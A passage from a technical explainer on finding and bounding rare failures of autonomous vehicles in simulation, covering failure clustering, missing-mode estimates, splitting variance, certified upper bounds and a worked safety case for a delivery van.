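No choice of distance separates the failures into "right" and "left" groups. The rightward gust at step 2 is closer to the leftward gust at step 7 (4.75) than the two leftward gusts are to each other (5.09), so opposite failures merge first. Straight-line distance also works poorly when a gust is delayed. Failure a is 4.4 away from the same gust five steps later, but only 3.1 away from no wind at all.

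Other methods require the tester to choose the number of groups. K-means, for example, places k centres so that failures lie as close as possible to their nearest centre. It always returns k groups, whether or not the system has k failure modes. On 100 failures from the original gust example, k = 2 gives modes A and B, but k = 3 splits A into weaker and stronger gusts.

Humeniuk and colleagues used two distance measures to reduce their driving failures to about 12 patterns. To remove near-duplicates, they compared the relative positions and speeds of the two cars over the last eight steps before the collision. They considered this measure too sensitive for grouping, because two cut-ins with slightly different sideways offsets can look like different failures. So they grouped the runs by first turning each one into a sequence of event codes, such as a cut-in or braking in the same lane. The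 distance between two sequences is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other.

This makes the groups easier to interpret, but timing still matters because steps without an event also have a code. For example, a run might have one cut-in, two steps of braking and a collision. Delaying all of these events by five steps takes five edits, while removing the cut-in and the braking takes only three.

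Humeniuk and colleagues chose the settings so that the groups matched about 100 scenarios that people had already sorted into seven clusters. The figure of 12 therefore partly reflects how finely those people divided the scenarios. The researchers then looked at the videos and found that the dominant patterns fell into just two categories, unsafe sideways manoeuvres and failure to slow down.

Counting groups instead of individual failures can also change which search looks best. For one of the two driving controllers, a genetic algorithm found 31% more failures than random search over the same starting conditions. But across both controllers it found only about 10% more groups, a difference that was not statistically significant.

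Grouping failures by cause is the most useful for repair and the hardest to do. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes how a small error in an early component, such as perception, can show up much later in the pipeline. Where a failure appears is therefore a poor guide to its cause. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites a study of 221 bugs in robot software that found failures often involve several components even when the repair changes a single file.

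A simulator helps because the tester can change one part of the system, replay the failures and see which ones disappear. *ROCAS* (2024) automates this search by re-running an accident with altered software settings and physical conditions. The researchers evaluated it on 144 cases from two open-source driving systems, but they sorted those cases into 12 types by the system's behaviour, the consequences and the driving scenario, not by cause alone.

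*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests instead counting a failure as new if the repairs for earlier failures would not prevent it. The engineer then needs a way to test the repairs, but not a full explanation of each failure. But a repair can also create failures, as the biased steering in the gust example did.

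### Clusters in the failures of a commercial truck planner

In their July 2026 study of a commercial truck planner, Warner and colleagues grouped failures by disturbance. In the scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway, and noise distorts the vehicle's perceived position. The standard deviation of the noise along the road is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, or 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres.

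The search for collisions used adaptive stress testing and a diffusion model, both described in the previous section. After training on 1,000 episodes, each method ran for 300 more.

| | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a collision | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of the noise | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Typical speed difference at impact | 12.8 m/s | 10.7 m/s |
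| Computing cost per collision, without training | $0.02 | $0.52 |

Stress testing produced far more collisions, but from less likely noise. Each log-probability is a sum that ends at the collision, so a later collision would also lower it. Warner and colleagues report that the diffusion model's failures were about as likely as ordinary noise.

Warner and colleagues then applied principal component analysis to 300 failures from stress testing. This technique finds the directions in which a set of noise sequences varies most, so that a few numbers can summarise each long sequence. K-means on these numbers gave three clusters. For each cluster, they converted the summary back into a full noise sequence, which they call an "eigenfailure". Replaying these sequences caused a collision in every scenario they tried.

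This replay is a good check that a cluster does not mix incompatible failures. If a tester put all the gusts from modes A and B into one cluster, the average gust would be about 2.2, which is safe. But the replay does not show that the three clusters are different weaknesses, because three variations of one failure would also pass. Warner and colleagues don't explain why they chose three. For noise along the road, the first three components explained only 40% of the variation, so the summaries leave out most of it.

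The choice of which failures to cluster matters more than the clustering method. Warner and colleagues clustered only failures from stress testing, although they acknowledge that it tends towards mode collapse. Their eigenfailures also include movement that did not help cause the crash. A collision requires the noise to shift the other vehicle to the left, but the agent had learned to shift it to the right first. The clusters therefore partly describe the search algorithm rather than the planner.

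Warner and colleagues say the same analysis would work for the diffusion model's failures, which they consider more diverse. But the evaluation produced only nine of these failures, too few to divide into reliable clusters.

### Taxonomies from deployment logs

Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, group recorded failures by their apparent cause. A vision-language model receives a few frames from before and after each failure and writes a short explanation. A second language model sorts the explanations into named groups. It repeats the sorting several times with differently worded instructions and merges the results into one list.

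The method was tested on RoboFail, a dataset of 100 simulated and 30 real recordings of robots failing at kitchen tasks. Experts had already defined eight failure modes for it. The merged list covered all eight, while single runs covered 90% on average. When the model assigned individual failures to the groups, it scored 85.5% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrong assignments. Assigning each explanation to the group with the most similar wording scored 32.4%.

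The explanations were less reliable, agreeing with the experts' explanations in 76% of the simulated cases but only 57% of the real ones. A language model also judged this agreement and the match between the two lists, so the check against human labels was partly automated.

Gupta and colleagues also applied the method to 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses. The videos show human drivers and have no expert labels to compare the results with. The groups it found included rear-end collisions, unsafe lane changes and right-of-way violations at intersections, and resembled the US Department of Transportation's categories of pre-crash situations.

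The most practical evidence that such lists are useful comes from an indoor robot. Gupta and colleagues used a list of the robot's failure modes, such as featureless walls and thin objects, to decide where to collect 40,000 more training examples. The robot's failure rate fell from 46% to 18%, compared with 34% when the same number of examples came from throughout the building. A list can therefore be useful even though, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, there is "no single canonical failure taxonomy" and the model's explanations may be plausible but wrong.

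### Could a mode still be missing?

Clustering arranges the failures that the tester has, so it can't reveal a mode with no failures in the sample. Statisticians have studied this problem since Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on wartime codes. The Good-Turing estimate uses the modes that appear exactly once. If n independent failures include f₁ such modes, then

estimated share of failures in unseen modes = f₁/n.

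If we remove one of the n failures at random, the chance that no other failure in the sample belongs to its mode is exactly f₁/n. The removed failure stands in for the next draw, so f₁/n estimates the chance that the next draw would belong to a new mode.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this idea to fuzzers, programs that test software with random inputs. After 12 hours on an image-processing library, one fuzzer had run 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths through the code had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447/63.6 million, or 7 × 10⁻⁶. After 24 hours it was 8 × 10⁻⁷.

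The estimate works less well when there are few modes. Suppose a tester draws ten independent failures in the gust example. About 20% of the time, all ten belong to mode A, so the estimate is 0 even though the unseen share is 15%. About 35% of the time, exactly one belongs to B, so the estimate is 10% even though nothing is missing. These errors nearly cancel when averaged over many sets of ten, but that doesn't help a tester who has only one set.

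The estimate improves slowly as more failures are collected. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the worst-case mean squared error with n failures is about 0.61/n, so the typical error with 300 failures can be as large as 4.5 percentage points. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) presents an estimator with much less bias, but the bias in the example is only about half a percentage point, and the large errors come from chance. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator can guarantee a small relative error for every distribution.

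An upper bound is often more useful than an estimate. Suppose the tester finishes the list, then draws n new, independent failures from the failure distribution, and all of them fall into listed modes. If the unlisted share were u, this would happen with probability (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

u ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

The unlisted share is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or about 1% when n = 300. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, derives this "rule of three" and explains why it applies only to an event chosen in advance. If the tester makes the list from the same 300 failures, they all fall into listed modes automatically. For that case, he bounds the largest single unseen mode at about 2.2% for 300 failures. Several unseen modes could be that size.

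Checking the list requires independent failures, and collecting them takes the simulations that the sampler was meant to avoid. In the gust example, one plain simulation in 630 fails, so collecting 300 failures takes about 190,000 simulations. Those would take more than three months at the truck simulator's pace. If the failure probability were one in a million, the tester would need 300 million simulations.

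Repeating the check weakens the bound. If one of the 300 failures belongs to no listed mode, the tester might add a mode and repeat the check with 300 new failures. As long as the unlisted share stays at 1% or more, each attempt has up to a 5% chance of passing wrongly, and the chance of at least one wrong pass in five attempts is up to 23%.

Li and colleagues solve this with a bound that stays valid no matter when the tester stops. It works like a bet against the claim that each test has at least probability u of revealing a new failure mode. In a simplified version, the tester starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + u after a test that reveals nothing new, and by u after a test that does. If the claim is true, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. For u = 0.01, the stake reaches 20 if the first 302 tests reveal nothing new, which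 is almost the same number of tests as the rule of three requires.

The full method also uses smaller bets and different starting times, because the chance of finding something new falls as the list grows. On recordings of AI coding agents, it gave tighter bounds than a Good-Turing bound adjusted for repeated checking. It requires independent draws and a fixed rule for what counts as new.

The grouping rule also determines how much appears to be missing from the list. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) analysed 1,533 short recordings from wearable motion sensors. The recordings contained 14 states when states were defined by activity alone, 44 when the definition included sensor tilt, and 78 when it also included movement intensity. With a still finer definition, about 95% of the estimated probability belonged to states with fewer than five examples. A tester could make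 any list of driving failures complete by defining a single mode called "collision", so a bound on the unlisted share means little without the grouping rule.

Even with a sensible rule, there may be too many rare modes to find. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes this problem for events that trigger hazardous behaviour. If one mode accounts for 10% of failures, 22 independent failures have a 90% chance of including it. If the same 10% is spread evenly over 1,000 modes, finding 90% of them takes about 23,000 failures, or nearly 15 million plain simulations in the gust example.

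### Why particles from one run do not count

The rule of three can understate the unlisted share when n is the number of failures from a sequential Monte Carlo run. In the version of the gust example with the flat margin, 79% of runs never reach mode B. If one of these runs finishes with 1,000 failures, all of them belong to mode A, and the formula gives an unlisted share below 0.3%, while the true share is 15%.

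The formula fails because these particles are not independent draws from the failure distribution. Many descend from the same few ancestors, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent draws would. More particles at the end would not help, because the run never reached B. The Good-Turing estimate has the same problem and would be 0, since the only mode found, A, appears 1,000 times.

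Böhme discusses a similar difficulty with fuzzers that choose new inputs based on earlier ones. In his experiments, the estimates were still fairly accurate, but they describe only what the same fuzzer would find if it kept running. They can also miss sudden progress. Ten minutes into one run, the fuzzer had executed 70.5% of the program's statements. Extrapolation predicted that this would rise to 71.7% after five more minutes, but it rose to 83.3%.

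Runs with new random numbers are independent, so the tester can apply the rule of three to runs instead of particles. If 30 runs produce no unlisted mode, the chance that a run finds one is below about 10%. This bound limits how often the sampler finds unlisted modes, not what share of the system's failures belong to them. A mode that the sampler almost never reaches could still account for most failures.

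Independent samples can still miss failure modes. A trained diffusion model can generate thousands of independent failures, but none will belong to a mode the network failed to learn.

### Ranking by probability and by severity

Once engineers have the list, they have to decide what to repair first. The simplest ranking uses each mode's probability, which is its share of the failures multiplied by the total failure probability. This requires a sampler that gets the shares right. The order also depends on how the failures are grouped. If three modes hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the failures, the first ranks highest. But if the other two share a defect, repairing that defect prevents 60% of the failures.

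A ranking by probability can hide the worst failures. Suppose the vehicle in the gust example has a third failure mode, C, in which it crosses into oncoming traffic. If C has a probability of one in a million, it raises the total failure probability from 0.00158 to 0.001581, an increase of 0.06%. That change is too small to detect in an estimate with a relative error of 10%, so an accurate estimate of the total is no evidence that C is absent.

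The check with 300 independent failures would probably miss C as well. C accounts for only 0.06% of failures, so there is about an 83% chance that none of the 300 belongs to it. The resulting bound would be correct, since the unlisted share is below 1%, but that share could include the most dangerous failure.

Weighting the failure modes by severity changes their ranking. If leaving the lane causes one unit of harm and a head-on collision causes 10,000, then C contributes 0.01 units per gust on average, while A and B together contribute 0.00158, so C accounts for 86% of the expected harm. This result depends heavily on the severities chosen. If a head-on collision counted as 100 units, C would account for only 6%. Pal and colleagues propose the same kind of weighting for states with little data, multiplying each state's probability by a number that represents its consequences.

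ISO 21448, a safety standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking, includes a diagram of known and unknown scenarios. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that the diagram shows the number of scenarios, not how much risk they pose.

To look for modes like C, the tester can run a second search with a stricter definition of failure, so that the safety margin reaches zero only when the outcome is severe. In the example, the failure distribution would then consist entirely of C, and the error in estimating a much larger probability would no longer hide C's probability. Warner and colleagues found that severe collisions were rarer than minor ones in their truck simulations, so the second search will usually need more stages than the first.

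## What can the results guarantee about safety in the simulator?

Engineers who have found and ranked the failure modes may want to make a claim about how safe the system is. Four claims are possible, each stronger than the one before:

1. This failure exists.
2. The failure probability is about p.
3. The failure probability is at most u, with a stated confidence.
4. No other failure mode exists.

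A sequential Monte Carlo run proves the first claim. It supports the second under conditions that the tester can only partly check. The third requires further independent simulations, and sampling cannot establish the fourth for a black-box system. All four claims apply only to the simulator and its disturbance model.

### A failure that anyone can reproduce

Every failing particle consists of a disturbance x and its trajectory. The same x always gives the same trajectory, so another engineer can rerun the simulation and see the system fail. This is true whether the tester found x by a lucky guess or in a run that had poor moves or lost a mode.

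The tester has to store x, the exact software version and the definition of failure. Some simulators also contain randomness outside x, for example when the result depends on which of several parallel processes finishes first, so a rerun with the same x may end safely. The tester must then either control this randomness or repeat the run many times and claim only that x often leads to failure.

The rerun proves that the safety margin reached zero, but the system is not always at fault. Warner and colleagues judged four collisions unavoidable and attributed five to the planner, and all nine are equally reproducible.

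### How accurate is the probability estimate?

The second claim rests on the product of surviving fractions, which is right on average when the levels are fixed. The variance of this product determines how far a single estimate typically is from the truth. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) calculates this variance for a program that replaces the k safest of n particles with new ones at each step.

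The result is easiest to follow for k = 1. Discarding the safest of n particles shrinks the remaining probability by a factor of about 1 − 1/n, so the program takes about n log(1/p) steps to get down to p, where log is the natural logarithm. Each step adds a relative error of about 1/n. These errors are independent, so their squares add up:

relative variance ≈ n log(1/p) × 1/n² = log(1/p)/n.

With n plain Monte Carlo simulations, the relative variance of the estimate is about 1/(np), where p is the failure probability. If p drops from one in 1,000 to one in a million, the relative variance doubles for splitting but grows 1,000-fold for plain Monte Carlo.

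The program draws n particles at the start and n log(1/p) replacements, so a relative error of e takes about (log(1/p)² + log(1/p))/e² draws. For the lunar lander and an error of 10%, that is about 22,000 draws, compared with 180 million plain simulations. By this formula, splitting needs fewer draws than plain Monte Carlo for any failure rarer than about one in six. In the gust example, with one failure in 630, the advantage was small because each replacement took ten simulations. With ten simulations per replacement, the two methods need the same number of simulations when the failure rate is about one in 350.

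These figures describe the best that splitting could do, because the analysis makes two idealised assumptions. The first is that no two particles have the same margin, which rules out a flat margin. The second is that every replacement is an exact, independent draw from the disturbance model below the current level. Bréhier and colleagues call this a severe limitation in practice. The drifting car meets this condition when it starts again from the level it has reached, because its future depends only on its position. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves only approximate such draws, and they make the particles depend on one another.

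Exact draws would also prevent lasting mode loss, because a fresh draw can land in any mode that the current level allows, whether or not another particle is already there. The formula therefore leaves out the largest source of error in the earlier examples. On Breitung's problem, with 500 particles and a fifth of them surviving each level, the idealised error is about 22%, but Kanjilal and Bect found that estimates were typically off by a factor of nearly 80.

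### Why a confidence interval from one run can be too narrow

A tester can calculate a 95% confidence interval from a single run by putting the run's estimate into the variance formula. The interval is valid only if the particles carry as much information as the same number of independent draws.

Suppose 100 particles survive a level, the program copies each of them ten times, and the moves barely separate the copies. The next surviving fraction is then only as accurate as an estimate from 100 particles, but its error is calculated using 1,000. The true error is √10, or about 3.2, times the calculated one, so a 95% confidence interval contains the true fraction only about 46% of the time.

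Losing a mode causes a larger error. If a run on Breitung's problem loses the main mode, it estimates the failure probability at about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, while the true value is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. With 500 particles and a tenth of them surviving each level, the formula gives a relative error of about 34% and an interval from 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. The true value is 57 times the upper end of that interval.

### What repeated runs do and do not cure

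The tester can account for the dependence between particles by repeating the whole run with new random numbers and treating each run as one observation. The standard deviation of the estimates from R runs, divided by √R, then estimates the standard error of their average without any assumption about how well the moves mix. This is why most of the studies described earlier report several runs.

Repeating the runs doesn't remove an error that they all share. In the injury study by Gyllenhammar and colleagues, for example, 36 runs gave similar estimates that were three to four times too high.

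Repeating the runs also doesn't protect against missing a mode that the sampler rarely reaches. In the gust example without warning, several runs could agree closely and all miss mode B, even though the estimate was unbiased. An upper bound therefore needs more than an unbiased estimate and a small spread between runs.

### An upper bound from tests without a failure

The simplest upper bound comes from plain simulation. The rule of three, which limited the share of unlisted modes, also applies to the failure probability itself. If n independent simulations all end safely, the bound is

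u ≈ 3/n with 95% confidence.

A few failures don't invalidate the method. With one failure the bound is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

The simulations must be independent draws from the disturbance model, and the tester must fix their number in advance. The system must also stay the same, so the tester has to restart the count after any repair. Particles from a splitting run don't qualify, because the algorithm selects them for being dangerous.

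This bound holds even if a search misses a failure mode, because it covers the total probability of all failures, including kinds that nobody has seen. But a tight bound requires many simulations. The 2,000 collision-free episodes of the truck planner give a bound of 0.15% per episode. To lower the bound to one in a million, Warner and colleagues would need three million episodes without a collision, which would take about four and a half years at the same pace.

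### A bound for weighted simulations

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound that allows the tester to favour dangerous simulations. They want to certify a set of starting conditions from which a controller should always meet its specification. They get the set from a simplified model, then check it in a more realistic simulator.

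In the terms used here, each disturbance comes from a mixture

q(x) = α s(x) + (1 − α) p(x),

where s(x) concentrates on the suspected failure region and p(x) is the disturbance model. Let Z be the likelihood ratio p(x)/q(x) if the simulation fails and zero if it doesn't. The average of Z estimates the failure probability, and Z can never exceed 1/(1 − α), because at least that share of the mixture is the disturbance model itself. If V is the sample variance of Z over N independent simulations, then with confidence 1 − β the failure probability is at most

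u = (average of Z) + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α)).

(The theorem as printed puts the last term under the square root, but its proof gives this form.)

The share of ordinary draws protects the bound against a missed mode. In the gust example with the flat margin, suppose the tester designs s from a run that lost mode B. With α = ½ and 100,000 simulations, about 50,000 gusts still come from the disturbance model, and about 12 of those land in B. Each of those 12 carries a weight of 2, which raises both the average and the variance. The bound is then typically 0.00194, above the true value of 0.00158, and the tester has also discovered B. If s had covered both modes, the bound would have been 0.00177. With s alone, the estimate would have been 0.00135, below the true value, with almost no variance.

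Plain simulation does nearly as well here, since 100,000 ordinary gusts give a bound of about 0.00180. But with one million simulations, the bound is typically 1.4% above the true value if s covers both modes, compared with 4.2% for plain simulation.

The experiments by Dietrich and colleagues are consistent with this. In a 12-dimensional drone problem with a failure probability of about 0.0137, one million weighted simulations gave a bound of 0.0138, while plain simulation gave 0.0143. The learned failure region had missed some failures. On an adaptive cruise control problem with a failure probability of 0.00845, the gap between the bound and the true probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of simulations, compared with 1/√N for plain simulation. That rate can't continue indefinitely, because the ordinary draws keep the variance above zero.

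Neither test involved very rare failures, for which the last term is a serious obstacle. At 95% confidence, this term is at least 8.6/N even if no simulation fails. That is nearly three times the rule-of-three bound, so weighting does not reduce the number of simulations needed to support a claim that the failure probability is below one in a million.

Sequential Monte Carlo can help to design s, but its particles can't replace the N simulations. The theorem needs independent draws from a known density, whereas the particles are dependent and the tester can't write down their density. The tester could instead treat each complete run as one observation. With fixed levels, each run gives an unbiased estimate between 0 and 1, so the same inequality applies with the last factor, 1/(1 − α), replaced by 1. The resulting bound holds even if the runs miss a failure mode, but with 36 runs its last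 term alone is 0.25.

### Learning a region that contains every failure

Deep-PrAE, the method in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), starts from the output of a sampler such as adaptive splitting. It trains a neural network on these samples to separate failures from safe disturbances, then builds an importance sampler from the learned failure region. The result is meant to be an upper bound on the failure probability. This bound is tight if the network can represent the true failure region well, and otherwise should be too high but still correct.

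Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, call this a "relaxed efficiency certificate" because it concerns estimating bounds on the failure probability accurately. They warn that samplers for black-box systems can otherwise produce dangerous underestimates that no diagnostic reveals. Their tests include driving algorithms.

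A learned region gives an upper bound only if it contains every failure. Samples alone can't establish that, so the tester also needs knowledge of the system that rules out failures in the places without samples. In the gust example with the flat margin, suppose the tester knows that a stronger gust is never safer than a weaker one from the same side. If none of 1,000 ordinary gusts landed in B, the strongest safe gust to the left was typically near −3.1. Everything between that gust and zero must be safe, and the tester counts everything beyond it as failure. This adds 0.00097 to mode A's 0.00135, for a bound of 0.0023. The bound is correct even though the sampler missed B. The argument would fail if a stronger gust could be safer than a weaker one, for example because it triggers an emergency controller.

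### A bound in the other direction

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, modify subset simulation for systems without an obvious safety margin. A score learned from labelled examples of failure and normal behaviour takes the margin's place. They also prove a bound that holds at every level of the run simultaneously, so the tester may stop early. With probability at least 1 − δ,

estimate ≤ (true probability)/δ.

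The proof tracks the ratio of the estimate to the true probability across levels. If this ratio doesn't grow on average, it is a supermartingale, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The betting argument behind Li and colleagues' bound, in which a stake rarely reaches 20, uses the same fact.

The paper's inequality gives a lower bound on the true failure probability, although one appendix describes the reported probability as "a statistically valid upper bound". The inequality can be rearranged as true probability ≥ δ × estimate, so at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the true probability is at least a twentieth of the estimate. This can show that a system is unsafe. If the requirement is at most one failure in a million and the estimate is one in 10,000, the true probability is at least five in a million, and the system misses the requirement.

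The inequality does not rule out a missed mode. It holds for a run that loses mode B and returns 0.00135, and even for one that loses every mode and returns zero.

Even the lower bound is proved only if the true chance of passing each intermediate level is at least 10%, the surviving fraction the program records. Sampling error makes the threshold slightly too strict about as often as slightly too lenient, so this condition can't hold at every level. With 20,000 samples per level, the discrepancy is only about 2%, which hardly matters beside a factor of 20, but imperfect mixing could matter more.

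Wang and colleagues tested the method on misclassified handwritten digits and on attempts to make a language model produce unsafe answers, not on vehicles. In the digit experiment, the average estimates were within 0.3% of the reference value, but the bound alone would have allowed estimates up to 20 times too high.

The table compares what each approach can contribute to a claim of at most one failure in a million, at 95% confidence.

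| Approach | If the sampler missed a mode | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulations without a failure | The bound still holds | 3 million simulations |
| Weighted draws from a mixture | The bound still holds but is looser | At least 8.6 million simulations |
| Repeated splitting runs with fixed levels | The bound still holds | At least 8.6 million complete runs |
| Deep-PrAE | The bound holds only if the learned region contains the mode | Depends on the problem |
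| SCARCE | It gives no upper bound, with or without the mode | Not applicable |

No method in the table can give an upper bound of one in a million on the failure probability from a modest number of simulations without an assumption about where failures can lie. Splitting can estimate such small probabilities with relatively few simulations because it concentrates on the dangerous regions it has found, but a bound that holds even when a failure mode has been missed requires simulations everywhere else.

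### Why sampling cannot rule out another mode

The fourth claim fails because simulation results can't distinguish between systems that differ only where no one has tested. Suppose a tester has run any finite number of simulations of a black-box system. A second system could behave identically in all of them but fail in a tiny region that none of the disturbances hit, and no analysis of the results could show which system the tester has. The convergence theorems don't solve this problem, because their conditions already assume knowledge about the modes.

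The tester can still put an upper bound on the probability of the unlisted modes, either as a share of failures or in total, but that bound never reaches zero. For example, a failure mode with a probability of one in two million has about a 22% chance of not appearing in three million simulations.

Knowledge about the system can rule out failures between samples. If the margin changes by at most one unit per unit of gust strength, a safe gust with a margin of 3 rules out failure within 3 units on either side, and a handful of gusts covers the whole practical range. The flat margin violates this bound because it jumps from 3 to 0. In the earlier driving problem, which has 96 dimensions, even a valid bound would leave far too many regions to check one at a time. Reachability analysis avoids checking them individually by processing whole sets of states.

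### Proofs that cover a whole set of conditions

Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states and computes, step by step, a set that is certain to contain every state the system could reach. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system has no failure modes under the stated conditions, not even ones that a sampler would miss. The calculation needs equations for the system's motion and its controller. It can't handle a camera, because nobody has exact equations for all the images a camera might produce.

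*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) replaces the camera with a statistical bound on its errors, computed by conformal prediction. In the basic form of this method, the tester records N independent trajectories and sorts the largest perception error from each, from smallest to largest. The bound is the value at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The largest error in a new trajectory from the same distribution is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it stays within the bound with probability at least 1 − α.

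Perception errors are often larger in some states than in others. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the state space into regions, each with its own error bound and share of α. They then use reachability analysis to account for every error within those bounds. The resulting sets contain the whole trajectory with probability at least 1 − α, which they set to 95%.

They tested the method on MountainCar, using a controller that relied on a neural network to estimate the car's position from blurred images. They collected 4,000 trajectories and used half of them to test the bounds. The reachability analysis covered 90 time steps and took between 96 and 283 hours, depending on the number of regions. With seven regions, the reachable sets were about 21% smaller in total width than those from the best version of an earlier method with time-based bounds. But the analysis took 256 hours, compared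 with 48 for the earlier method.

Such a result covers every starting position in the stated range and every error within the bounds, which no sampler can do. But it leaves up to 5% of trajectories uncovered, so even if every set is safe, it shows only that the failure probability is at most 5%. To lower that limit to one in a million, the method would need at least 999,999 recorded trajectories just to give a finite error bound, or nearly seven million with seven equally weighted regions. The method also requires known dynamics, a fixed controller and recordings of the true state.

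A safety proof applies only under its stated conditions. The formally verified MountainCar controller in the neural bridge sampling study could still fail, because its proof covered only cars that start at rest. A sampler can look for failures just outside a proof's conditions.

### Statistical guarantees for combined scenarios

Statistical model checking, like sequential Monte Carlo, treats the system as a black box. It usually runs plain simulations and sets their number with an inequality, commonly Hoeffding's, which requires ln(2/β)/(2ε²) simulations to estimate a probability to within ε with confidence 1 − β. At 95% confidence, that is about 18,400 simulations for ε = 0.01 and 1.8 trillion for ε = 10⁻⁶. The method therefore suits questions such as whether a car obeys a rule in 90% of cases.

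A new scenario normally requires a new set of simulations. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by simulating short pieces of road separately: a straight section, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve. To estimate what happens on a straight road followed by an intersection, the method reweights the intersection simulations so that their starting states match the states in which cars leave the straight road. A small automaton tracks how much of the safety rule the car has already violated or satisfied, such as whether it has used its one permitted near-stop.

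Pomalapally and colleagues compared 28 combinations of route and rule. They ran 1,000 simulations of each piece of road and, for reference, 1,000 of each complete route. Most of the estimates were within 0.06 of the reference, but the largest difference was 0.116, which they attribute to a mismatch between the states at the end of one piece and those at the start of the next. With 15 minutes of simulation for each piece, the combined estimates differed from their own long-run values by 0.029 on average, compared with 0.039 for estimates from 15 minutes on the complete route. When both approaches had the same total computing time, the deviations were almost equal, at 0.038 and 0.039. The benefit therefore comes from reusing simulations for many routes.

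The method requires a controller whose actions depend only on the current state, which excludes software that also uses earlier images. The states in which one segment ends must also overlap with those in which simulations of the next segment begin. If cars leave a curve at a speed that no intersection simulation started from, reweighting can't supply the missing case. This is similar to a lost mode, and more simulations from the same starting states won't fix it. The study gives no confidence bound for the combined estimate, and errors of several percentage points are far too large to support a claim about failures that occur once in a million runs.

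## How can the results support a safety case?

The guarantees so far apply only to the simulator. A company that wants to put a vehicle on the road has to make a safety case for driving there. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. It does not promise that nothing will go wrong. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) calls safety-relevant incidents inevitable once automated vehicles drive in real traffic.

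### A short safety case

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the van stays in its lane in strong wind". Evidence is anything relevant to the claim, such as test results or wind records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers split a large claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test. They often diagram the case in Goal Structuring Notation, as *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) does for a driving model tested in simulation.

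Suppose the vehicle from the gust example is a delivery van that will drive itself across one exposed bridge. The top claim is that the van is acceptably safe on this bridge in daylight at up to 50 km/h. The company defines "acceptably safe" as leaving the lane in at most one gust in 500.

| Claim | Evidence | What sampled failures contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The engineers have looked thoroughly for ways the van can leave its lane | Hazard analysis, incident reports, simulation | Finding hazards: each failure is an example that anyone can replay |
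| 2. They have dealt with the most serious ones | Repair records | Setting priorities: the probability and severity of each failure mode |
| 3. The remaining failure probability is at most one in 500 gusts | A probability estimate and an upper bound | Estimating risk |
| 4. Claims 1 to 3 hold for the version that will drive | Tests of the final software | Retesting after each change |
| 5. The simulator represents the bridge well enough | Wind records, sensor recordings, track tests | Nothing directly |
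| 6. The operator will notice and correct what the tests missed | Monitoring, a plan for suspending service | A way to reproduce and study new incidents |

Claims 1 to 4 together support the conclusion that the van is safe enough in the simulator, and claim 5 extends that conclusion to the bridge. Claim 6 is included because the others could be wrong. Sampling cannot establish that the engineers have found every failure mode, so claim 1 is weaker than that. Claim 3 therefore needs both the sampler's estimate and an upper bound that includes unknown modes.

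### When the gusts are stronger than the model assumes

Claim 5 is easy to get wrong. Suppose the engineers fitted their disturbance model to records from a sheltered weather station, so they set the standard deviation of the gusts to 1 when it is 1.2 on the bridge. The van still leaves its lane when a gust is above 3 or below −3.5.

| | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
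| Mode A | 0.00135 | 0.00621 |
| Mode B | 0.000233 | 0.00177 |
| Failure probability | 0.00158 | 0.00798 |
| B's share of failures | 15% | 22% |

The van actually fails in one gust in 125 (0.008), about five times as often as the simulator predicts and four times as often as the company allows. With six million plain simulations, the tester would have reported a 95% confidence interval from 0.00155 to 0.00161. More simulations would just narrow the interval around the wrong failure rate. The upper bounds from the previous section have the same problem.

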